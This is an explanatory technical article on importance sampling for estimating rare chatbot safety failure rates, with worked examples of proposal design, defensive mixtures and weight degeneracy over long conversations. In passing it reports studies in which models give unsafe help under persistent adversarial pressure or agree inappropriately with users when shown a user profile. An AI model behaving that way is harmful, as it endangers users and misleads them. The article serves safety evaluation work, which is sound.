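# Importance sampling of conversation histories for estimating rare chatbot safety failures

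## Rare failures and the idea of reweighting

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a rare event. An investigator samples from a distribution in which the event is common, then multiplies each result by a correction factor so that the average estimates the event's probability under the original distribution. Engineers and physicists have used the method for decades. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems have very many users and their remaining failures are often rare. At a billion replies a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) starts from a more extreme case, in which more than a billion people run AI agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce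 many failures.

### What the failure rate measures

A *history* is everything in the model's context when it replies: stored memory, the user profile and all turns up to and including the user's latest message. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, gives an example of why the whole history matters. Early in a conversation, a user puts raw chicken on a cutting board. Later, the user suggests making a cold tomato dish on the same board, now empty, without saying whether anyone has washed it. The last message looks harmless on its own, and simply giving a recipe is the wrong answer only because of the earlier turn.

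A *failure* is a reply that a fixed judge marks as breaking a stated safety rule. The *judge* may be a person, a program or another language model. It has to stay fixed because a stricter or more lenient judge would measure a different quantity. Its mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

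The *deployment distribution* p gives the frequency p(h) of each history h in real use of the model under test. The *failure rate* μ is the probability of failure per assistant turn under that distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied something close to this definition at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything that came after each one, and had a new model write the next reply. A fixed grader then labelled only that reply. The histories only approximate the new model's deployment distribution, because they contain an older model's replies and the new model would have written different ones.

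The same team measured failure rates in real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the team's graders marked 3.7 assistant turns per 100,000 as unsafe help with self-harm, 15.9 as help with violent wrongdoing and 110.2 as disallowed sexual content.

Two things must happen for a failure to occur. A certain history has to arise, and the model, which normally picks its words partly at random, has to give a bad reply to it. Write r(h) for the probability that the reply to history h is a failure. The failure rate is then the average of r(h) over real use:

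μ = Σ p(h) r(h), summed over all histories h.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the randomness in models' replies to fixed requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to several small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A single safe reply is thus weak evidence that r(h) is zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* instead studies models with no randomness in their output, so r is either 0 or 1 for every input and the only randomness is in which input arrives. Neither experiment used conversation histories, but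 together they cover both parts of the formula.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could come from one history in 100,000 that always produces a failure, or from a model that fails once in 100,000 replies regardless of the history. Testing risky histories more often helps only in the first case.

Two studies give good reason to think that r(h) varies with the history. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a language model played a persistent hostile user against three open-weight models. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% after about fifty, though the study used only two harmful prompts. Failures can also become more frequent without a hostile user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found across 14 models that placing a matching user profile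 directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement with the user by 6.97 percentage points.

### Per turn, per conversation, per user

A failure rate can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured per turn or per conversation. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 500 scripted medical conversations of three turns each with eight models. In every script, a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat and keeps asking about medication. The judge marked 26.4% of replies as unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, an average of about 47%. The rate per conversation was 71.6%, counting any conversation with at least one unsafe reply as a failure. If the three turns had failed independently, that rate would have been 87%. It was lower because failures cluster, with some conversations and some models failing repeatedly while others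 stay safe.

If each assistant turn fails at rate μ, a conversation with T assistant turns contains a failure with probability at most Tμ. The probability is lower if failures cluster in the same conversations. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per turn, at most 1 in 10,000 ten-turn conversations contains a failure, and a person who receives 1,000 replies in a year has at most a 1% chance of encountering one.

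Published figures use all three units, so comparing them takes care. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million interactions with Claude, reports that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figures describe the users' condition, not how well the model answered, so they help estimate p(h), the frequency of risky histories, but not r(h).

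### The cost of counting

*Direct sampling* means drawing n histories from the deployment distribution, letting the model reply once to each, and dividing the number of failures by n. The expected number of failures is nμ. When μ is small, the standard deviation of that number is close to √(nμ), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about

√(nμ) / (nμ) = 1/√(nμ).

An error of 10% therefore requires nμ = 100, or a hundred observed failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million draws. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, arrive at the same number and call such a budget entirely infeasible for multi-turn conversations. For each draw, the model must process a possibly long history and generate a reply, which the judge must then assess. Halving the error requires four times as many draws.

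Smaller tests often end without a single failure, which does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is μ, the probability of no failures in n draws is (1 − μ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nμ), which falls to 5% when nμ is about 3. Zero failures in n draws therefore gives an upper bound of about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 10,000 draws without a failure are still compatible with a rate of 30 in 100,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 draws without a failure.

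This limit applies even to a developer with access to its own traffic. Williams and colleagues had a sample of about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. At the self-harm rate of 3.7 failures per 100,000 turns, sampling one turn from each conversation would yield about 26 failures and a reasonable relative error of about 20%. But a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations. Williams and colleagues list such tail risks as a limitation of their method.

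### Why searching for failures gives no rate

*Red-teaming* looks for failures where they are likely, with people or programs searching for inputs that make a model break its rules. It is the right tool for discovering that a failure exists and for collecting examples to fix. But as Wang and colleagues point out, automated attack methods show whether someone can push a model into a violation, not how likely a violation is across a realistic population of users.

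Tests built from hard cases have the same gap. OpenAI chooses examples for some of its safety tests because they are likely to elicit bad responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. Williams and colleagues give figures for a set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, but the corresponding rate in production was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, more than a thousand times lower.

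No single constant converts failure rates on a hard test set into production rates. On prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0%, yet in production the graders marked 11.4 turns per 100,000. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate for the same category fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Nobody has established how the mix of conversation histories in a hard test set relates to the mix in real use, so the test failure rate can't be used to estimate the production rate.

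### Reweighting

Importance sampling also looks where trouble is likely, but it keeps account of how far each choice departs from real use. The tester picks a *proposal*, written q, which gives the probability q(h) of drawing history h for the test. Multiplying and dividing by q(h) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

μ = Σ p(h) r(h) = Σ q(h) · [p(h)/q(h)] · r(h).

The right-hand side is an average over histories drawn from the proposal instead of from real use, each weighted by the ratio p(h)/q(h), called the *importance weight*. If the test draws each long conversation with a distressed user 500 times as often as it would occur in real use, a failure in one of them counts as 1/500 of a failure. Histories that the test draws less often than they occur in real use get weights above 1.

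The tester draws n histories from q and has the model reply once to each. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the histories whose replies the judge marks as failures, divided by n. As long as the unmodified model writes the replies, each reply has the same probability given its history in the test as in use. That probability cancels out, so the weight depends only on how probable the history is in use and under q.

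The identity requires q(h) to be above zero for every history that occurs in real use and can lead to a failure. A history that the test can never draw contributes nothing to the estimate, however badly the model handles it. Under this condition, the estimate is unbiased for any choice of q, so its average over many repeated tests equals μ. The estimate from a single test may still be far from μ. In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, Owen (2018) says that the method can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

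The same algebra applies whether the randomness is in the replies or the inputs. Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, so their weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reply. ARC changes the distribution of inputs, as a tester of histories would, but its inputs are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) in which every position is independent of the others. In a conversation, each message responds to the ones before it, which makes p(h)/q(h) much harder to compute.

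### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's traffic divides into two groups. Risky histories make up 0.1% of it, and the model fails on 1% of them. Ordinary histories make up the other 99.9%, and there the model fails once in a million replies. The true failure rate is

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 1.1 in 100,000. Risky histories account for about 1.0 of that and ordinary ones for about 0.1.

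Direct sampling with 10,000 draws would include about ten risky histories and produce 0.11 failures on average. About nine in ten such tests would find no failures. A test that found one would give an estimated rate of 10 in 100,000, about nine times the true rate.

Now suppose the tester draws 5,000 of the 10,000 histories from each group, keeping the proportions of real use within each group so that all its histories have the same weight.

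| Group | Share of real use | Share of test | Weight | Failure probability | Expected failures in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 |

The test now produces about 50 failures, nearly always from risky histories alone. Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 0.5%, about 450 times too high. Reading a red-teaming result as a rate is the same mistake. With weights, the 50 failures add up to 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0 in 100,000. This estimate is usually below the true rate by 0.1 in 100,000, the share from ordinary histories, because only about one run of the test in 200 finds a failure among them.

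## What theory says about choosing a proposal

The even split in the worked example was an arbitrary choice. Any proposal that can reach every failure gives the right answer on average, so proposals differ in the variance of the estimate, meaning how widely the results of single tests scatter around the true rate. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) recounts that statisticians derived the lowest-variance proposal in the 1950s for systems that always respond to a given input in the same way. Engineers who simulate wind turbines derived the one for systems with random output, such as chatbots, much more recently.

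### The best proposal

If the tester can change the probabilities of both the history and the reply, the best proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as real use. It gives each failing pair of history and reply the probability p(history, reply)/μ. Every weight p/q then equals μ, so every draw contributes exactly μ to the average, the variance is zero, and a single draw is enough. Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that nobody can use this proposal, because the weight is μ, the number that the test is supposed to find. It is still a useful target, and a good proposal approximates it by raising the probability of every failure by about the same factor.

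A tester who tilts only the histories leaves the replies to the model, and some randomness remains under any proposal. With one reply per history, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ p(h)² r(h)/q(h) − μ²].

Drawing a history more often lowers its term in the sum at the rate p(h)² r(h)/q(h)² per unit of q(h), so the benefit shrinks as q(h) grows. At the best allocation this rate is the same for every history, since otherwise the tester could reduce the variance by moving draws from one history to another. This makes q(h) proportional to p(h)√r(h). *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proves this result for random simulations in general. The variance is then [(Σ p(h)√r(h))² − μ²]/n, the lowest that any choice of q can achieve.

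Because of the square root, if one history fails 10,000 times as often as another, the tester should oversample it only 100 times as strongly. Drawing histories in proportion to the failures they cause, with q(h) = p(h) r(h)/μ, is more intuitive but no more accurate than direct sampling, so long as every history has some chance of failure. Each term in the sum becomes p(h)μ, so the terms add up to μ and the variance is (μ − μ²)/n, the same as for direct sampling.

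The square-root rule requires r(h) for every history, and a tester who had those numbers could average them over real use and skip the test. Chen and Choe therefore split the budget of n draws. A pilot run uses some starting proposal, a regression on its results estimates r(h), and the remaining draws come from the proposal that this estimate implies. If r(h) follows a known formula with a few unknown parameters, the best pilot size grows as n^(2/3), so the pilot takes a shrinking share of a growing budget. Without such a formula, the best size grows roughly as n^((d+4)/(d+6)), where d is the number of features that describe an input. The exponent is 0.75 at d = 2 and 0.98 at d = 100, where the pilot's share hardly shrinks as the budget grows. Conversation histories are closer to the d = 100 case, and if only one reply in a million fails, a pilot run produces almost no failures from which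 to estimate r(h).

Using a model's own predictions instead of a pilot has its own risk. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) uses importance sampling to choose which examples to label when testing a classifier. Its experiments showed that trusting the classifier's own probabilities can lead to overconfidence, especially when they are very high or very low. A language model that scores histories for risk could easily have the same problem. Errors in its very low scores would matter most, because the test would rarely sample those histories.

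*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best rule for sampling test inputs for AI systems and recommends applying it to coarse groups of inputs, because single inputs are too large and complex. It leaves experiments with this grouping to future work. The worked example uses such groups, which makes its arithmetic easy to follow.

### The two groups again

In the worked example, 0.1% of histories were risky and failed 10,000 times as often as the rest. Under the even split, a single ordinary failure adds 1.998/10,000, or about 20 in 100,000, to an estimate that should be 1.1 in 100,000. This happens in only about one run in 200, but it makes the true standard deviation about 1.3 times the failure rate. The other 99.5% of runs contain about 50 failures from risky histories, all with equal weight, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√50, or about 14%, of the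 estimate.

The table compares this with other ways of dividing 10,000 draws.

| Share of draws on risky histories | Chance of seeing an ordinary failure | True standard deviation, as a multiple of μ | Error reported by a run with no ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (direct sampling) | 1.0% | 3.0 | usually no failures at all |
| 9.1% (square-root rule) | 0.9% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 14% |
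| 91% (in proportion to failures) | 0.09% | 3.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.1 | 10% |

As the tilt increases from 9% to 99%, the true error grows ninefold while the reported error shrinks. A tester who tuned the proposal to minimize the reported error would raise the tilt and increase the true error.

In this example, a typical run's estimate is close to the true rate because ordinary histories cause only a tenth of the failures. If they failed 20 times in a million instead of once, the true rate would be 3.0 in 100,000, but nine in ten runs of the even split would still give an estimate of about 1.0 in 100,000, with a reported error of 14%.

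The best split has about a ninth of the variance of direct sampling, so an error of 10% takes about 1 million draws instead of 9 million. The ordinary histories limit the gain, because even if every draw went to them, their failures alone would contribute about an eleventh of the variance of direct sampling. Drawing several replies per history doesn't change how the replies are divided. Cao and Choe's formula for that case samples about equal numbers of histories from the two groups but gives each ordinary history ten times as many replies as each risky one, so risky histories again receive about 9% of the replies.

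Larger gains require finer groups. Suppose we knew that all the ordinary failures came from 1% of ordinary histories, which failed once in 10,000 replies, and that the other 99% never failed. The best proposal would then divide its draws about equally between the risky histories and this 1%, and the variance would be about 275 times lower than with direct sampling. This gain depends on the other 99% never failing, and the test would miss any failures there because it draws no samples from them.

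### Scarce failures and unequal weights

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the variance into two parts, which makes the pattern in the table easier to understand. Let s be the share of test draws that end in failure. Let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. Then

variance/μ² = (1/n) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s].

The first term measures how rare failures are in the test. The second measures how unequal their weights are and is zero when the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor.

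Direct sampling gives every history the same weight, so the bracket, about 91,000, comes entirely from the scarcity term. The even split cuts the scarcity term to 199 but has a dispersion term of about 16,500. Under this proposal, one failure in 10,000 comes from an ordinary history and has a thousand times the weight of the others, and these few failures cause almost all of the variance. Moving to 99% risky histories lowers the scarcity term by another 99 but raises the dispersion term to about 825,000. Once failures are reasonably common in the test, making them more common reduces the variance only a little, while sampling too few ordinary histories can increase it a lot.

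The same paper shows this with proposals that alter a model's replies. Training pushes the proposal toward failures, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal concentrated on the failures that were easiest to produce, and the estimates were far too low. When it was too strong, failures remained rare and estimation took more computation.

When guiding a proposal, undersampling cases that fail is a more serious mistake than oversampling harmless ones. Oversampling harmless cases wastes draws and leaves fewer failures in the test. Undersampling failures gives those that are drawn very large weights, or leaves them out of the test altogether. This favors a broad definition of "risky" that includes many harmless conversation histories over a precise one that leaves out some routes to failure.

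### Defensive mixtures

The standard protection against very large weights is to mix some of the deployment distribution into the proposal. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes

q(h) = λp(h) + (1 − λ)q₀(h),

where q₀ is the tilted distribution and λ is the share of ordinary draws. Since q(h) is at least λp(h), no weight can exceed 1/λ. For rare failures, the variance is also at most about 1/λ times that of direct sampling, however badly the tester chose q₀. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

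The even split is nearly such a mixture, with λ = 0.5, and its largest weight is just under 2. The example also shows that capping the weights helps little when failures are very rare. One failure with weight 1/λ adds 1/(λn) to the estimate, which is small compared with μ only if n is much larger than 1/(λμ). This requires at least as many draws as direct sampling. The mixture therefore limits the harm from a bad tilt, but it improves on direct sampling only if the tilt is well chosen.

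Hesterberg's main example is a power utility whose oil stocks run short in about 0.3% of simulated winters. A shortage can arise in December, January or February alone, or through a combination of months. A mixture of ordinary draws with a single tilt toward bad conditions was about 12 times as efficient as direct sampling at estimating the probability of a shortage, and a mixture with a separate tilt for each of the seven combinations of months was about 55 times as efficient. Without the ordinary draws, the single tilt's weights would have had no upper limit. Hesterberg warns that the observed weights might not reveal this, because a run may contain no draws from the neglected part of the shortage region. Chatbot failures can also arise in several ways, for example through a stored user profile or gradual pressure over many turns, and a mixture can include a component for each.

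The tester doesn't need to know in advance which proposal in a mixture is best. Control variates are corrections based on quantities whose true average the tester already knows. In *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, He and Owen (2014) cite Owen and Zhou's 2000 result that these corrections keep a mixture's variance within a fixed multiple of the best single proposal's variance. For ten proposals in equal shares, the multiple is ten, because a tenth of the draws come from the best one. He and Owen consider equal shares too cautious when there are many proposals, and they optimise the shares instead.

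Hesterberg's cap of 1/λ on the weight holds only if the tester decides once, at the start, whether to draw the whole history from p or from q₀. Angell and colleagues instead mix the original model back in at every token. If the original model has share α at each step, each step's ratio is at most 1/α, but the weight of a reply with T tokens can reach (1/α)^T.

### Stratified draws and normalised weights

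*Stratification* fixes the number of draws from each component in advance. Hesterberg recommends it for every mixture, and in the oil example it made the estimate of expected shortage cost about 1.3 times as efficient. The worked example uses it too, with exactly 5,000 draws per group, but it lowers the variance there by less than 0.01%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from whether an ordinary failure appears in the sample, which fixed group sizes don't affect.

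*Self-normalised* weights help when the tester can compute how probable one history is relative to another, but not the absolute probability of either. Dividing the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights, instead of by the sample size n, removes the unknown constant. The resulting estimate is biased, but the bias usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Unlike ordinary weights, self-normalised weights require a proposal that can produce every history that occurs in use, including those that never lead to a failure.

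Even an ideal proposal can't bring the variance of the self-normalised estimate to zero. Owen shows that the best proposal is proportional to the probability in use times the distance between the outcome and its true mean μ. For a failure rate, this puts half the draws on failures and half on non-failures, which gives a relative error of about 2/√n. An error of 10% would therefore take only 400 draws. In practice, the larger difficulty is that the weights of harmless draws now affect the result. Hesterberg estimated the 1% tail of a normal distribution from 40 draws, using a proposal centred on the edge of the tail. The mean squared error, in the same units throughout, was 0.068 with ordinary weights, 2.5 with direct sampling and 4.1 with self-normalised weights. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution reduced the self-normalised figure to 0.24. For small probabilities, Hesterberg advises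 using ordinary weights where possible.

### Tuning a proposal from pilot runs

The *cross-entropy method* replaces guesswork about the tilt with repeated pilot runs. The tester first chooses a family of proposals with adjustable settings, then

1. draws a sample from the current proposal, which at the start is often p itself;
2. keeps the failures, each with its importance weight;
3. picks the settings under which those weighted failures are most probable;
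4. repeats the process with the new proposal until the settings stop changing.

Each round moves the proposal toward the member of its family closest to the zero-variance proposal. Cao and Choe stress that the choice of family limits how good the resulting proposal can be. Their version uses mixtures of normal distributions, which can cover several separate regions of failure.

Angell and colleagues use the method to set how strongly they intervene on the model, how much of the original model they mix in, and where in the reply the original model takes over. They first generate replies under randomly chosen settings, then pick the best combination from a grid, using a tenth of their requests. Because they tilt the replies themselves, the zero-variance proposal is the right target for them.

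The standard method aims for the share of risky histories among weighted failures, which is the wrong target for a tester who tilts only histories. In the two-group example, the true share is 91%, and the table shows that drawing risky histories at that rate is no better than direct sampling. A typical pilot run leads to a worse choice. It contains no failures from ordinary histories, so the method sets the risky share to 100% and the next round never draws an ordinary history. Cao and Choe avoid the wrong target by aiming at the best proposal for random outputs, which requires an estimate of r(h). Taking a fixed minimum share of draws from p guards against excluding ordinary histories.

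Reusing the pilot draws also needs care. Hesterberg notes that choosing a proposal by its estimated variance introduces some bias, and that if the family of proposals is very flexible, the one that appears best covers only the histories already in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids this by drawing a fresh sample for the final estimate after tuning.

### How many draws a proposal needs

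A proposal that differs greatly from its target needs a very large sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure this difference by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average over the target distribution of the logarithm of target probability divided by proposal probability. They show that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of this divergence, and that a much smaller sample usually gives a wrong answer. For rare failures, the target is the deployment distribution restricted to failures. Each additional unit of divergence multiplies the required sample by about 2.7, so the sample can become impractically large when the divergence grows with every turn of a conversation.

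The rule works when the logarithms of the weights lie close to their average, which they don't under the even split. The divergence is about 5.8, which suggests 340 draws, but a test of that size would contain fewer than two failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that handles such cases. The estimate approaches the true rate if and only if w/(nμ) becomes small for nearly all failures that occur in real use, where w is the failure's weight. This ratio is the amount a single failure adds to the estimate, divided by the true rate. With 10,000 draws, it is 0.018 for a risky failure and 18 for an ordinary one. Ordinary failures would keep distorting the result until the number of draws was well above 180,000.

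A tester can't check this condition directly, because it involves μ and failures that the test may never have produced. The common substitute is to estimate the variance from the draws and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound because, for any given tolerance, there is a sample size by which it will very probably report success, no matter how difficult the problem is. In one of their examples, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million draws and did not reflect the actual error.

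They suggest instead calculating the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights, averaging this share over repeated runs, and accepting the sample if the average is below about 1%. They also describe a case in which this test fails. If a single outcome accounts for about half of the target's probability but hardly ever appears under the proposal, all the observed weights are equal and the sample looks perfect.

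The usual summary of unequal weights is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. It equals the actual number of draws when all weights are the same, and it is close to 1 when one draw carries nearly all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects it to another measure of the distance between target and proposal, the chi-square divergence, and shows that a sample much larger than this distance requires gives a small absolute error.

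A small absolute error is not very informative when failures are rare. Direct sampling with 10,000 draws has the maximum effective sample size of 10,000, yet it usually estimates a rate of zero, which is wrong by only 0.000011. The tester should therefore also calculate the effective sample size over the failures alone. Under the even split, it is about 5,000 over all draws but about 50 over the failures, and the second number matches the reported error of 14%. In the rare run that contains an ordinary failure, the figure for all draws stays at about 5,000, but the figure for the failures drops to 1.1 because one failure carries 95% of their total weight. That run overestimates the rate by a factor of about 19, and the low figure gives the tester a reason to distrust the estimate. The other 99.5% of runs give no such warning, because neither figure can reflect failures that the test did not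 draw.

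## Why weights break down over long histories

In the two-group example, each history had one of two weights, and each weight came from a single ratio. A real history results from a long series of random choices: who the user is, what they write first, how the model answers, what they write next, and so on. Its importance weight is the product of one ratio for each choice whose probability differs between the test and real use. Even if each ratio is close to 1, their product can be far from 1.

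### Which factors cancel

Let z stand for whatever precedes the first message, such as the stored profile, together with the opening topic. Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t and aₜ the model's reply. A history that ends with the user's T-th message has the probability

p(h) = p(z) · ∏ p(uₜ | past) · ∏ π(aₜ | past),

where π is the model under test and "past" means everything earlier in the conversation. The first product runs over the T user messages and the second over the T − 1 replies between them. The proposal's probability q(h) splits up in the same way, so any factor that is the same in the test and in real use cancels from p(h)/q(h).

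If the tester tilts only the profile or the opening topic, and users with a given profile then write as they would in real use, every factor except the first cancels. The weight is then p(z)/q(z) however long the conversation is, so length alone does no harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point about single replies, where a longer fixed prompt adds no factors to the weight but each additional generated token adds one.

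If the tester also changes the distribution of user messages from p to q, the weight gains one ratio p(uₜ | past)/q(uₜ | past) per turn. Angell and colleagues give the formula for the opposite case, in which an unsafe version of the model writes the replies and the user model stays the same. The probabilities of the user's messages then cancel, leaving a product of ratios for the replies. They haven't tested this formula on conversations.

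Logged conversations can need weights even when nobody deliberately changes the sampling distribution. If an older model wrote the replies, the probabilities of the users' messages cancel, but the weight still includes the ratio π(aₜ | past)/π_old(aₜ | past) for each reply. A tester who also oversamples risky logs multiplies the product of these ratios by another ratio that corrects for the oversampling.

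### How fast the effective sample shrinks

Suppose that each user message is angry with probability 10% in real use and 20% in the test. In both cases, a user simulator draws the tone and then writes a message in that tone in the same way, so the ratio of a message's real probability to its test probability depends only on its tone. The ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for an angry message and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for a calm one. A conversation's weight is the product of these ratios. Over 50 turns, a typical test conversation has ten angry messages and a weight of about 0.11, while a typical real conversation has five and a weight of about 6.3. Fewer than 5% of test conversations have five or fewer angry messages.

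The logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so 0.3 per turn is a mild tilt. If the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the log of the weight has variance 0.09T after T turns, and the effective sample size is exp(−0.09T) times the number of draws.

| Tilted turns | Median weight | Effective share | Effective draws out of 10,000 |
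|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 91% | 9,139 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 41% | 4,066 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 111 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.01% | 1.2 |

At 100 turns, about one draw in 740 carries half of the total weight. Statisticians call this *weight degeneracy*.

The exponential decay doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any proposal that can produce everything that occurs in real use, the effective share in a very large sample equals exp(−D₂), as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes. D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order two, another measure of the distance between p and q, and it adds up across turns when the turns are independent. With the angry-message tilt, the effective share is 94% for one turn and 4.8% for 50 turns.

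Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove a more general result in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. The proof assumes a process that keeps returning to similar situations, which a conversation need not do. Under this assumption, the weight of almost every path shrinks toward zero like e^(−cT), where c is the average divergence per step (0.045 in the table), and the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with T. The average weight stays at 1 only because a few paths have enormous weights. A test of ordinary size will probably contain none of these paths, and it will then usually underestimate the failure rate, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

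Word-level ratios accumulate even faster. Instructing a user simulator to write more aggressively changes the probability of almost every token. Suppose the simulator's text differs from real users' text by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01 nats per token (the nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms). Over 20 user turns of 100 tokens each, the divergence totals 20 nats. By the exponential rule for sample size, estimating even an ordinary average, such as the mean length of a reply, would take about 500 million draws, about 50 times as many as direct sampling needs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

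At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even the zero-variance proposal raises the probability of each failure by a factor of 100,000, or 11.5 nats, however long the conversation is. The useful increase in log probability is therefore limited, while accidental differences in wording keep adding to the log weights as the conversation gets longer. Tilting only the choice of tone, then having an unchanged simulator write the words given that tone, avoids this because the word-level probability ratios cancel.

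That solution isn't available for old replies in a log. Nine earlier replies of 300 tokens each, at 0.01 nats per token, add up to 27 nats. Williams and colleagues don't reweight these replies, accepting some bias to avoid unmanageable variance.

### When tilting every turn still works

A low effective share over all draws can be harmless, because the estimated failure rate depends only on the weights of the failures. Suppose one chatbot sometimes fails when the last of 50 user messages is angry, whatever came before, and another sometimes fails when at least ten of the 50 are angry. Each chatbot's chance of failure in such a history is small and constant. The table gives the variance of the estimate as a multiple of the variance under direct sampling, again with a tilt from 10% to 20% angry messages.

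| What leads to failure | All 50 messages tilted | Only the last message tilted |
|---|---|---|
| An angry last message | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Ten or more angry messages | 0.08 | 0.99 |

For the first chatbot, 49 of the 50 ratios are unrelated to failure. They multiply the variance by about 20 and make the test far worse than direct sampling. For the second chatbot, the same tilt makes dangerous histories 23 times as common, and every failure has a weight of 0.11 or less, so the variance falls to about a twelfth. Tilting only the last message barely helps in this case. A tester who doesn't know which kind of failure the model has can't tell from the tilt alone whether it will help.

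*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* provides evidence that many small tilts can work together. It estimated how often GPT-2 Small, an early language model, would produce particular rare tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Once the proposal was trained, about 349 draws for texts of 10 tokens, 255 for 30 tokens and 1,103 for 50 tokens were enough to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs. The training penalised divergence at every token, which the paper suggests may explain why the method kept working on longer texts. However, 50 tokens is half of one user message in the calculation above, and the event was far simpler than a safety failure.

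### Tilting only the start

The safest way to limit the weights is to tilt only the distribution of the user profile z and leave the rest of the sampling unchanged. For example, a tester can oversample users whose stored memory includes a history of self-harm, then let the conversations run as they would in real use. If the profiles are drawn from a defensive mixture, the cap on the weights holds for conversations of any length.

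The gain depends on how well the start of a conversation predicts failure. Suppose 1% of users have a certain profile, and the model fails about 100 times as often with them as with other users. They would then account for half of all failures. The square-root rule would raise their share of the test to about 9%, but the variance would fall by only 40%. The ninefold gain in the worked example required a group with which the model failed 10,000 times as often as with the rest. Few profiles or opening topics are likely to predict failure that strongly, especially if the failure depends on what happens thirty turns later.

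Angell and colleagues switch back to the original model partway through a reply, so only the first tokens contribute ratios to the weight. This suits failures that depend on how a reply begins, such as whether it opens with a refusal. In a conversation, a tester could sample the first few user messages from a distribution that favours failures and the rest from the ordinary one. Failures that need continued pressure would still be rare in such a test.

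### Dropping ratios after the failure

Simulating a conversation takes a lot of compute, so a tester may want to judge every reply, not just the last. The simplest approach multiplies the number of failures by the weight of the whole conversation. The weight applied to a failure at turn 5 of 50 then includes 45 ratios from messages the user wrote after the failure.

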